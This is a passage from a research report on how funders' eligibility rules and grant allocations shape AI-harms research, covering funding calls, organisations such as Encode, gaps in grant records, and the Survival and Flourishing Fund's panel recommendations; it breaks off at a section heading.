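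Other research, such as *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), examines how well people and AI systems detect synthetic evidence. The share of fakes caught is a poor measure of trust, because someone who calls every recording fake will catch them all. The study therefore has to include genuine recordings as well, and the applicants would need to explain why a better detector wouldn't solve the problem.

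### Unequal access to agents

None of the calls plainly covers the access measure, though it is arguable under five. For the joint multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists agentic inequality as out of scope, but its explanation mentions only "technical interventions" that target disparities. An applicant could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a measurement isn't an intervention. The heading names the whole subject, though, so the table marks the project ineligible.

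The foundation has nevertheless supported work on the same subject. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, acknowledge support from it and from the Future Impact Group. (One of the four authors works at the foundation.) They divide the inequality into availability, quality and quantity, and suggest ways to measure it:

- the share of people who use agents, by income group and region
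- the gap between free and paid agents on the same tests
- the results when stronger and weaker agents negotiate with each other

This paper was conceptual, though, and collecting the data would cost far more. Sharp and colleagues say these measurements should be a first priority, and note that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are still largely unmeasured.

Another possible source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) describes a separate group of advisers who judge applications by how they serve fairness. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* lists an expected award of $400,000 for the 2025 round, which could pay for a serious first attempt at the access measure. "Fairness" is too broad a term to allow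 a confident mark in the table.

### What rewording can change

Sometimes an applicant needs to change only the justification. For the governance call, the bank team could keep every line of its code and explain that the same kind of shared fault might disable power grids or military systems. That might have satisfied Coefficient Giving. For most of the other calls, the applicants would have to change the research itself:

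| Project and call | What would change | What the researchers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence study, British systemic grants | Length: five surveys in one year instead of nine in two | Any effect that takes longer than a year |
| Dependence study, OpenAI's call on teenagers | Participants: ages 13 to 17, with added safeguards | Findings about adults |
| Dependence study, Schmidt Sciences | Method: experiments on how a model's behaviour changes in long conversations | Much of the time and money for following users |
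| Access measure, Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call | Question: do agents raise the incomes of small traders in poorer countries? | Evidence about courts, public services and politics |
| Access measure, Humanity AI | Method: an American tenants' union leads an audit of landlords' agents and campaigns on the results | A picture of the whole population |
| Evidence study, Coefficient Giving's governance call | Question: would governments still trust recordings used to check compliance with an AI treaty? | Findings about ordinary juries and voters |

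Some of these changes are cheap. A one-year dependence study would still be more than ten times as long as the four-week trials, and paying its participants $20 a survey would cost $50,000. Other changes amount to a new project. The treaty study would need inspectors or diplomats as participants, and they might react to doubtful recordings differently from a jury. These examples don't show how often researchers make such changes.

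### Gaps in the rules and shortages of money

Strictly speaking, none of the five projects falls between the rules, because each is arguably eligible under at least one funder's rules. The access measure comes closest, since its chances depend on how reviewers interpret five sets of terms written for other work.

The other four projects are eligible but poorly funded. The British systemic grants were oversubscribed, like OpenAI's mental health call. The AI Security Institute received over 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20, or fewer than 7%. The winners got only seed money. The institute had said in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that it would later invite bids for more substantial proposals, but it did not repeat the call in the same form. The jobs tracker is limited by how long its funding lasts.

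Funders also make exceptions, so an unfavourable mark isn't always final. Coefficient Giving was prepared to make them in its governance call. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an adviser can add an application that would not otherwise qualify, though *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes this as rare. Applicants who don't know anyone at a funder are probably the least likely to benefit from exceptions.

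## Do funding rules make organisations split their work?

Rewording one application takes little effort, but a group that has to reword every application might find it easier to split into one team for catastrophic risk and another for present-day harms. Research on escalating harm would probably suffer most, because someone has to trace how a small failure leads to a large one. No systematic study has shown that eligibility rules caused any AI organisation to split this way. But some rules do keep teams and budgets separate, and studies of scientists in other fields give some indication of how people respond to a funder's wishes.

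### What the rules keep apart

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had the most explicit rule requiring separate projects. In 2026 it ran a main grant round and three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. An organisation could enter several rounds, but each application had to describe a distinct project with its own budget, plan for impact, and team or responsible person. An institute that studied both the electricity use of data centres and the failures of AI agents in banks would have needed two projects to enter the climate and main rounds.

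The organisation would not have needed to split into two institutes, because the fund lets universities and other large organisations submit several applications, provided each comes from a distinct lab or project. Work that links the two subjects is harder to place. A study of whether power shortages could set off failures in AI-run banks would have had to go into one project or the other, and the climate round's own reviewers read only the applications to that round.

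For most research on AI harms, however, this clause matters little, because catastrophes and lesser harms both belonged in the fund's main round. Three panels of advisers, for the main, freedom and fairness tracks, could all consider any eligible application in that round. The main panel had six members and $10 million to $20 million to distribute, and the other two each had three members and $2 million to $4 million. A group that studied both discrimination by algorithms and the concentration of power could therefore present both subjects to all three panels in one application.

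In its governance call, Coefficient Giving discouraged proposals for new organisations with "broad or multifaceted objectives". It recognised that many effective organisations pursue several goals, but advised founders to start with a focused mission, get good at it, and expand gradually. This advice gave existing organisations no reason to break up, and a single project could cover several of the call's subjects. The advice could still make mixed organisations rarer over time, though this would be hard to measure because nobody keeps a record of institutes that never opened. For example, a founder who wanted one institute to study both chatbot dependence and loss of control over AI would have had to start with one of them.

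An established group that wanted to broaden its work faced a different obstacle. Coefficient Giving expected organisations seeking general support to stay close to what they had already done well, and recommended that those whose plans diverged significantly apply for a project grant instead. A civil-rights organisation that followed this advice when it moved into catastrophic risk would have run the new work as a separate project with its own budget, at least until it had some successes in that area. This sensibly limits the funder's risk, but it also makes it easier for an organisation to continue its existing work than to change.

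Both funders also want applicants to explain how the work serves the funder's own aims. Often this only adds paperwork, but it has a greater effect when the explanation determines what staff work on. If a grant pays someone to reduce catastrophic risk, that person can't easily spend half the week on tenants' complaints about letting software, even if the same fault causes both the risk and the complaints.

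### How researchers adapt

Scientists in other fields have had to deal with funders' preferences for much longer than AI researchers have. In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) compared interviews with experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made researchers more dependent on outside money. The physicists' strategies differed between countries because funding conditions differed, and top scientists behaved differently from the rest. The physicists' adaptations affected their research, including its quality and how innovative it was.

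According to *The art of getting funded*, its findings extend to other fields that need a lot of resources and have shifted from regular university funding to external grants. A long study of chatbot users would fit that description fairly well. A philosopher who writes about accumulating harm needs little besides time, so can probably ignore funders more easily.

Organisations can adapt to funding rules without changing the subject of their research. In *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorts researchers' responses into four kinds: changing the resource environment, changing how they acquire resources, changing how they use them, and adapting the content of the research. An organisation that seeks funding for its work on bias from one foundation and for its work on catastrophes from another has changed how it acquires resources. It may go on doing exactly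 the same research, although Laudel holds that all four responses affect the content of research.

*Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016) reviews what sociologists and policy scholars had learned about such effects. It reports a good deal of "window dressing", in which scientists describe their work so that it appears to match a funder's priorities. But the priorities also lead researchers to move towards mainstream, applied and low-risk topics, partly because they expect reviewers to prefer them. Grants can also discourage people from changing topic, because reviewers favour proposals that build on an applicant's existing expertise. Some scientists get round this by starting new work with money from a grant for something else, which the literature calls bootlegging.

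These conclusions rest on a few interview studies, which mostly rely on researchers' own accounts of how they changed, and those accounts can be wrong. Gläser and Laudel themselves conclude that little is known about how grant funding affects the content of research, and even less about unsuccessful applicants.

Two cases in their review show how much the effect of restrictions depends on whether researchers can get money elsewhere. In 2001 the Bush administration allowed federal funding for research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells but not on new ones, and it did not restrict research paid for with other money. Furman and colleagues found that American research with these cells declined until 2003, then recovered from 2004 to 2007 thanks to international collaboration and elite universities with easy access to other funds. In France, by contrast, the law required researchers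 to get permission for any work with these cells and to show that it was likely to bring significant therapeutic advances. Brunet and Dubois found that French research stayed small and became fragmented among many groups that concentrated on particular diseases and did not collaborate.

The French case comes closest to showing that a rule can break up a field. But French scientists could not avoid the law, whereas an AI researcher turned down by one foundation can apply to another. American stem-cell research is therefore the better comparison, and that field as a whole recovered within a few years. The recovery came from institutions with wealthy backers, so it is weak evidence that a small group with one funder would also recover.

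Spare money also affects whether researchers follow a funder's priorities or only appear to. Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared national research programmes in the Netherlands and Canada. Dutch scientists, who had some regular funding to fall back on, used the programmes to expand work in the chosen areas, while Canadian scientists used them largely to keep their existing research going. An AI institute short of money might likewise list a new grant under "catastrophic risk" while its staff continue much the same work as before.

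### What it costs to change a topic

The economist Kyle Myers has estimated how much it costs to change the direction of scientists' research. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a two-part study of targeted NIH funding calls, each worth roughly $2 million to $3 million, on narrow topics such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

Myers tested whether winning funding changed what scientists did. Because winners tend to have better proposals than losers, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

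Myers estimated how much money it would take for scientists to change direction, using the amount each call offered, how similar a scientist's earlier work was to the call's subject, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists pass up large sums in distant subjects but pursue smaller sums in familiar ones, their choices indicate how much they would need to be paid to move. By this estimate, a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is a common change in the data. None of NIH's common grant types pays that much.

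*The elasticity of science* (2018), Marginal Revolution's summary of the working paper, states the cost differently. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), describes the money needed as an amount "in expectation", meaning the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. If the $4 million is also an expected amount, a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a prize of about $20 million.

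Familiarity with the subject influenced scientists' decisions about whether to apply for funding far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists in the top percentile of similarity to a funding call were much more likely to apply than others. The effect of being in the top percentile was about 100 times that of being at the 80th.

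It is uncertain how far these figures apply to AI research. A biomedical scientist may have to replace equipment, staff and years of training, while someone who studies AI's effects on welfare offices could study its effects on power companies with much the same surveys. Changing the justification for a project is easier still. Myers measured how far scientists moved from their earlier work, not whether they described the same work differently, so scientists could find it hard to change topic and still often relabel their projects.

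*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who switch discipline are at a disadvantage as early as PhD admissions, before they have much reputation or expertise to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. But the switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptionally influential work. A sociologist who wants to join an AI safety group, or a computer scientist who wants to study loneliness, may meet similar doubts.

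### Selection instead of conversion

If it costs this much to change what researchers study, a funder with an ordinary budget will have trouble doing it. It can more easily find people who already do the work it wants and help them hire and train others. The field then changes because some groups grow faster than others, even if nobody switches topics.

An invented example shows how this could look like a split. Suppose that a field has 20 research groups, of which four study both catastrophic risk and present-day harms. Two funders, each with a narrow remit, then pay for eight new groups of the kind they prefer:

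| What the groups study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only catastrophic risk | 8 | 16 |
| Only present-day harms | 8 | 16 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Share that study both | 20% | 11% |

The field is more divided at the second date than at the first, although no group has split or dropped a subject. Someone who compared the two dates might wrongly conclude that the funders had made groups separate the two kinds of work.

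*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) provides some evidence that the design of grants affects who seeks them more than what recipients do with them. Myers and Tham asked 4,175 American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant, and randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included riskier projects and projects less related to current work. Varying the grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% changed the probability of picking a given option by only one or two percentage points. Professors offered more money were more inclined to expand their existing work and less inclined to explore.

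Only about 3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although those who did resembled the rest in their publications and grants. A more serious limit for this question is that the survey varied money and time but not the subject of the research. Researchers might react more strongly to being told they may study only catastrophes than to being given three years instead of four.

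In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call "industrial selection", which can reinforce itself. A company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and lets them work as they like. The researchers are honest, but the money helps them publish, publications help them win promotion, and their approach becomes more prominent. The paper focuses on technology companies that have profits to protect, with examples from tobacco, soft drinks and social media. But the process doesn't depend on the funder's motives, so a foundation that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophes could change the field in the same way by funding people who agreed with it.

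Wider eligibility rules might bring researchers back to intermediate harms if narrow rules had led them to change topics. But if the narrow rules mostly selected people who already worked on eligible topics, a funder that widened them would still receive proposals mainly from the specialists it had helped to train. Even so, Myers estimates in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. A well-paid call for research on accumulating harm might attract good researchers who already work on related subjects, even if it persuaded few others to change topics.

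### An organisation that broadened

Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, began with present-day harms and later added extreme ones. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*, she had joined a successful campaign against a Californian plan to set bail terms with an algorithm that critics considered racially biased.

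In January 2024, Encode's stated concerns were still mostly those of AI ethics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Sneha Revanur* (2024) lists biased algorithms in the justice system, facial recognition, surveillance, privacy and the erosion of democracy. By 2025 its concerns were broader. It celebrated a new law setting guardrails on AI in nuclear matters and pressed Congress to pass two bills against sexual deepfakes. By 2026 it had shortened its name from Encode Justice to Encode. In an interview that year, Qureshi said it leads a coalition of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

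Encode's own words suggest that it combined safety with its earlier cause, justice, rather than giving up justice when it changed its name from Encode Justice. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, described Encode Justice as a movement for "safe, equitable AI". A testimonial on Encode Justice's old website also mentions safety and justice together.

Encode's supporters also come from both sides. Encode's *Donate* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which are known for their concern with extreme risks, along with the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which are not catastrophic-risk funders. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies, but accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees. This makes it more dependent on foundations,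 so if their rules forced groups to choose a side, Encode should have felt that pressure.

Why it broadened is less clear. The prospect of money from catastrophic-risk funders could have played a part, but Encode's list has no dates, so one can't tell whether the grants came before or after the change. Staff may also have become more worried as AI improved. Political strategy is another plausible reason, since a bill has a better chance if both conservatives and actors want it. Revanur told Qureshi that in very uncertain situations, "If you do everything, you will win." The shorter name may also have been more acceptable to people who distrust talk of justice, though that is a guess.

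Encode is also an advocacy group, and breadth helps advocates more than it helps researchers. A campaigner can speak about both nuclear weapons and deepfakes without the years a scientist would need to become an expert on either. Any group that tried to cover both and ran out of money would also be much harder to find than Encode, which has a website and a list of donors.

### Other reasons for separate organisations

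American tax law is a simpler explanation for some pairs of organisations. Charities that receive tax-deductible donations can do only limited lobbying, so many set up a sister organisation that can do more. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, has supported both, so any rules he has about which subjects to fund can't be the reason they are separate.

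At Cambridge, a large grant seems to have added a university centre without dividing an existing one. Academics founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI's opportunities and risks more broadly, opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The philosopher Huw Price helped to found both, but the newer centre had never been a department of the older one. Specialisation would also explain why there are two centres, because the older one works on pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

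The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, made a similar shift to Encode. It became known for criticising social media that competes for people's attention, and in 2023 its founders began warning publicly about AI as well. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, which gave an organisation worried about technology enough reason to take up the subject. The founders also presented the two problems as connected, so their beliefs may explain the change better than any grant.

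None of these organisations clearly split to satisfy a funder, but they are a few well-known survivors, so they can't show how common such splits are. A fair test would start with groups that did separate their work and use budgets, board minutes and interviews with people who left to find out why. It would also compare them with similar groups that didn't depend on the same funder. If the comparison groups split just as often, specialisation or staff disputes would explain the splits better than the funder's rules.

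## Where does the grant money go?

Public grant records help to date the change at Encode. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $50,000 for Encode Justice. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for the group under a new name, Encode AI Corporation. Encode had probably begun to broaden before the larger grant, so the money is unlikely to have started the change, though the hope of getting it may have contributed. Both grants were for general support, so the lists don't show whether they paid for work on nuclear weapons or on deepfakes.

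Anyone who tries to work out how much grant money goes to intermediate harms will easily find funding totals but repeatedly struggle to find which subjects the money was spent on.

### What is missing from grant records

All of the nearly 90 entries on the fund's 2025 list are for general support of an organisation, a project or a researcher. Readers therefore have to guess the subject from the recipient's name, which is hard to do with names like Medronho or Topos Institute.

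Some grants are never published. Coefficient Giving's database shows about $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, but the organisation itself has put the figure at about $50 million. Unpublished grants may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures may have been counted differently. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants, bases its figures on Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its author doesn't know the total for the unpublished ones.

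Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total to that of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, would also count some dollars twice. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, but $9.62 million of that came through Lightspeed. Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Where the two overlapped, the fund credited the money to Lightspeed in its total of recommendations, and to itself or a sister company in its total of payments.

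Regranting causes the same problem. In 2024 the fund recommended $1.14 million for Longview Philanthropy, Manifund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, all of which make their own grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund pools money from four AI companies and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. A dollar from Schmidt Sciences could therefore appear in both its own accounts and the AI Safety Fund's.

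The fund does not always pay the grants it lists. Of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. One public copy of the 2024 list includes $244,000 for a Social Science Research Council programme on the risks of commercialising AI, but the fund's current list does not. The grant may have fallen through, since the fund warns that it may not complete grants that prove difficult to arrange.

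For anyone interested in eligibility rules, the worst omission from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published data is rejected applications. In its reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 critique by one of its evaluators, the fund mentions about 120 proposals in the 2025 round. If nearly 90 of them received something, about 30 received nothing, and the fund doesn't publish what those 30 wanted to study. Other applicants drop out earlier. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a small advance called a speculation grant, and the fund says more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had one.

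Even a complete list of grants would not show what researchers still need. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a proposal for a public database of projects, outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it can use or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

### Twenty-five grants, sorted by title

Coefficient Giving's database normally gives each grant a title, a recipient, a broad subject area and an amount. One page of it, from before Open Philanthropy changed its name, lists 25 grants related to AI, apparently from 2025. The following rule sorts them by title alone:

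- *Intermediate harm*: the title names a harm of this kind, such as lost jobs or discrimination.
- *Arguable*: the title mentions AI's effects in general but no particular harm.
- *Unknown*: the title gives only an organisation, lab or initiative, or says only that the money is for general support or running costs.
- *Another subject*: everything else, such as export controls or training courses.

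| Category | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate harm | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Arguable | 1 | $3.6 million | 13% |
| Unknown | 7 | $16.6 million | 59% |
| Another subject | 17 | $7.8 million | 28% |

(One of the 17 grants in the last row has no published amount.)

The arguable grant went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts Research". Research on impacts could well include lost jobs or lower wages, but the title is too general to confirm this. Some of the other marks are also debatable. The largest grant, $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, is in the "unknown" row because governance can cover almost anything. Counting governance as a subject would move the grant down a row and reduce the unknown share to 40%.

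No title names an intermediate harm, but that is weak evidence of neglect. On these figures, anywhere from none to 72% of the money could have reached such work. The share is probably near the low end, because most recipients in the unknown row are known for technical or governance work on advanced AI. However, Epoch AI, which received $4.1 million in general support, studies AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities.

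The page also covers only part of what the organisation funds. Staff filed 24 of the grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and the other under global catastrophic risks, so a lack of grants on lesser harms is not surprising. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised the 2026 call on global health and wellbeing to the university's researchers. A grant from that call would probably have a different label, so someone who searched only for AI risk could miss all of its $10 million to $30 million.

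A better count would cover several years and every department, and two people would code each grant separately. They would also have to read the recipients' publications, because titles alone don't show what most of this money funded.

### A dataset of $764 million

In 2026 a forum user published a much larger record, a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to the middle of that year. It covers 129 people and organisations and includes about $764 million in itemised grants. The events fall into 18 directions of research and activity, which the compiler grouped into four families:

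- *Foundations and strategy*: broad reasoning about global risks, theories of idealised agents, how machines might learn values, and forecasting.
- *Technical safety*: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests of dangerous abilities, control of AI systems, and similar work.
- *Governance and infrastructure*: governance, field-building and rules about what to disclose.
- *Capabilities*: the growth of what models can do.

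None of these families is about jobs, discrimination, dependence on chatbots or trust, though governance comes closest. This omission doesn't show that nobody funded research on social harms, because the compiler set out to record the history of AI safety, and most of that funding would fall outside it.

Some of this money is in the dataset under other labels. The Canadian government's institute paid for research on forged evidence in court and on bias against dialects, but its $36.5 million is listed under evaluations. The British institute's initial £100 million seems to be counted as field-building, so its grants for work on social systems fall under that label too if they came from that budget. Field-building comes to $326 million, or 43% of the total, partly because the compiler added large government programmes to it. Anyone who took these labels literally would conclude that no money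 had gone to projects that earlier calls had clearly invited.

Other subject totals are just as doubtful. According to the dataset, interpretability has received only about $1 million in itemised grants, and the compiler concludes that research on it has far outpaced its funding. Yet one grant on the page of 25 gave $1.56 million to Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks as they train. The dataset counts the mathematical theory behind that work as part of interpretability, but the grant was for operating expenses, so a count by stated subject would easily miss it. If a count can miss so much of a well-known technical field's funding, a small total for a social subject would be weak evidence that the subject received little.

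The overall sum also calls for caution because it comes from only 79 entries, averaging almost $10 million each. Many entries are a funder's total for a year or a government's announced budget, some of which may never be spent as planned. For Open Philanthropy, the itemised grants add up to $177 million and the annual totals to about $305 million. The compiler lists the two series separately and warns readers not to add them.

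Government programmes account for about $339 million of the itemised sum, or 44%, nearly all of it since 2023. This matters for intermediate harms because the British and Canadian programmes were among the few that accepted such subjects without any argument about catastrophe. With governments providing this much of the money, a change in their policy can now affect the field as much as a change of mind at a foundation.

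### Totals for work on present-day harms

No comparable dataset seems to exist for funders of work on present-day harms, so the best available totals are the ones that funders announce. They cover different periods and very different kinds of work:

| Funder | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
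| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | 2025 round | General support, mostly for AI groups |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years, pledged | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| Humanity AI | $8 million | May 2026 | First pooled grants |
| MacArthur Foundation | $10 million | February 2026 | Grants that support Humanity AI's aims |
| OpenAI Foundation | $100 million | 2025 and 2026 | Community groups, arts and local journalism |
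| British systemic safety grants | £4 million | First round, opened 2024 | Research on the systems that society depends on |
| European AI & Society Fund | €1.8 million | One set of renewals | General work of 14 organisations |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, at most a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The grants announced so far, which are Humanity AI's first pooled grants and MacArthur's related ones, total $18 million, about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The imbalance is large in both comparisons, though neither measures research.

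Estimates of funding for present-day harms depend heavily on how grants are classified. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's $100 million for community groups would make the total look far larger, although little of that money pays for research on harm.

Ford's planned $700 million for 2027 is even harder to classify, because the foundation has not yet explained how AI fits into its new programmes. Counting the whole sum as funding for work on present-day harms would make that work look well funded, but leaving it out would miss any AI projects Ford funds.

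Higher total spending also doesn't mean more research on intermediate harms. Much of Coefficient Giving's billion will pay for computing, security and technical staff, whereas a study of chatbot users mainly needs participants and time. A funder with a smaller budget could therefore support more such studies if it wanted to. On the present-harm side, though, only a quarter of Humanity AI's first $8 million went to grants that list research or analysis among their purposes.

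### Three panels and one pool of applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides more detail than the others because it publishes each panel's recommendations. About 86% of the $34.3 million in its 2025 round went to AI, about 7% to preventing pandemics and other biological risks, and the rest to other subjects, including longevity and forecasting. The AI share is one person's estimate from reading the recipients' websites, and it could reasonably be anywhere from 82% to 89%.

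In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Freedom panel and a Fairness panel to its main one. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* explains that some values have become associated with the political left or right, so a panel that looks for consensus may neglect them. The fund wanted strong supporters of each value to judge applications. It calls a society fair if morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free if people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful.

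The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) included several intermediate harms in its Fairness and Freedom tracks. The Fairness track sought work on monopolistic practices, abuses of power based on unfair discrimination, and unequal access to AI. The Freedom track listed privacy, self-government, and whether anyone will hear free speech when people's attention is so limited. The fund regards fairness and freedom as steps towards reducing future catastrophic risks.

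Applicants could request either panel or both, but all three panels drew on the same pool of eligible applications. The eligibility rules therefore cannot account for any difference between the panels' recommendations, which makes the round a useful check on how much the rules explain.

### How the fund divides the money

The fund calls its method the S-Process, for "simulation process". Each of the twelve evaluators draws curves that show how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant, given what the applicant has already received. An evaluator sets at least the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would do no good. Tallinn, the donor, draws similar curves for the evaluators to show how much money he thinks each should control.

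Software then allocates the budget in small steps, for example $1,000 at a time. It finds the evaluator Tallinn most wants to give the next $1,000 to and assigns that money to the applicant the evaluator currently values most. It updates the curves and repeats. Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end.

If a curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is

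*a*(1 − *x*/*m*)

where *a* is the value of the first dollar and *m* is the amount at which further money becomes useless.

A hypothetical example shows why the published results are easy to misread. Anna and Ben evaluate two of the sample projects described earlier, the bank simulation and the study of dependence on chatbots. Anna values the first dollar for the simulation at 10 and the first dollar for the dependence study at 6. Ben values only the dependence study. The value of each further dollar falls to zero once a project has received $100,000. Anna and Ben take turns spending the donor's money until each has spent $50,000. The second row of the table shows how Anna would spend all the money herself.

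| Who controls the $100,000 | Bank simulation | Dependence study |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben, $50,000 each | $50,000, all from Anna | $50,000, all from Ben |
| Anna alone | $62,500 | $37,500 |

In the first row, Anna likes the dependence study but gives it nothing. Ben's money keeps reducing the good hers could do there, so the simulation is always her better choice. A zero in the published list can therefore mean that someone else was already funding the project. It can also mean a conflict of interest, because in at least one past round evaluators could not fund groups they had ties to.

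The fund adds a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' curves with equal weight. Its recommendations appear in a separate column, as if they came from another panel.

### What each panel supported

| Panel | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share | Fund's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $11.78 million | 62% | $14.97 million | 44% | $6 million to $12 million |
| Freedom | $3.29 million | 17% | $13.99 million | 41% | $2 million to $4 million |
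| Fairness | $2.26 million | 12% | $1.80 million | 5% | $2 million to $4 million |
| Averaged | $1.69 million | 9% | $3.58 million | 10% | None given |

In 2025, the Freedom panel distributed more than three times the top of its estimate, while the Fairness panel distributed less than the bottom of its own. The amounts depend partly on how much Tallinn chose to entrust to each evaluator, so the Fairness panel's shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the fund had lost interest in fairness. The Freedom panel's recommendations more than quadrupled even though Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson held two of its three seats in both years, so the evaluators' tastes are unlikely to explain all of the increase.

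The panel's name is also a poor guide to what it supported. Its members were chosen for their commitment to freedom, but they gave much of their money to familiar organisations concerned with catastrophe. Their largest recommendations included $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, and $749,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation.

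Individual grants differ more sharply:

| Organisation, 2025 | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $0 | $0 | $170,000 | $0 | $170,000 |
| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | $0 | $0 | $141,000 | $0 | $141,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 | $706,000 |
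| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | $344,000 | $92,000 | $0 | $32,000 | $468,000 |

Only the Fairness panel supported the first three. The BERI-CLTC Collaboration links the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative with a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, so even this group isn't purely concerned with present-day harms. The three received $506,000 in total, which was 28% of the panel's money but only 1.5% of the round. Most of the panel's remaining money went to organisations that other evaluators also supported. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI received $318,000 from the Fairness panel and $431,000 through the averaged curves.

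These three grants are the best sign that a different panel can fund work that others would pass over. But the main panel might have funded some of them if the Fairness panel had not, as Anna would have done for the dependence study. The published amounts can't rule that out, but the evaluators' original curves might, and the fund lets evaluators share their own curves if they respect others' anonymity.

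### A grant for research on accumulating harm

ACS Research (Alignment in Complex Systems) is the group of Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its 2025 recommendation was among the twenty largest in the round, and almost all of it came from the Freedom panel. The group had received $64,000 in 2024, before the paper appeared. Some of the increase may be a response to the paper, though the whole round also grew and the money was again for general support.

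A fund concerned with humanity's survival was thus willing to support the group behind a leading account of accumulating harm. Kulveit and colleagues had already connected that harm to catastrophe, so they could easily satisfy any relevance rule. A group that studied the early stages of the same process, without claiming that it could end in permanent disempowerment, might have found such a rule harder to satisfy.

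Part of the sum also depended on other donors. The recommendation included a matching pledge of $306,000, under which the fund would pay $1.50 for each dollar they gave, so ACS Research had to raise $204,000 by the end of 2025 to collect the full pledge. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the fund's calculations, which credited them with the outside money they would have to attract. Groups with generous supporters could benefit more from this than other groups.

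The Fairness panel recommended nothing for ACS Research, which is surprising at first because one of its three members, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, proposed the accumulative hypothesis. She may have thought the group worth funding but seen that the Freedom panel was already funding it. The Fairness panel also had far less to spend, which could explain the omission. Or its members may have judged the work less favourably than the Freedom panel did. The list is consistent with all three explanations.

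### Why the panels are not a clean experiment

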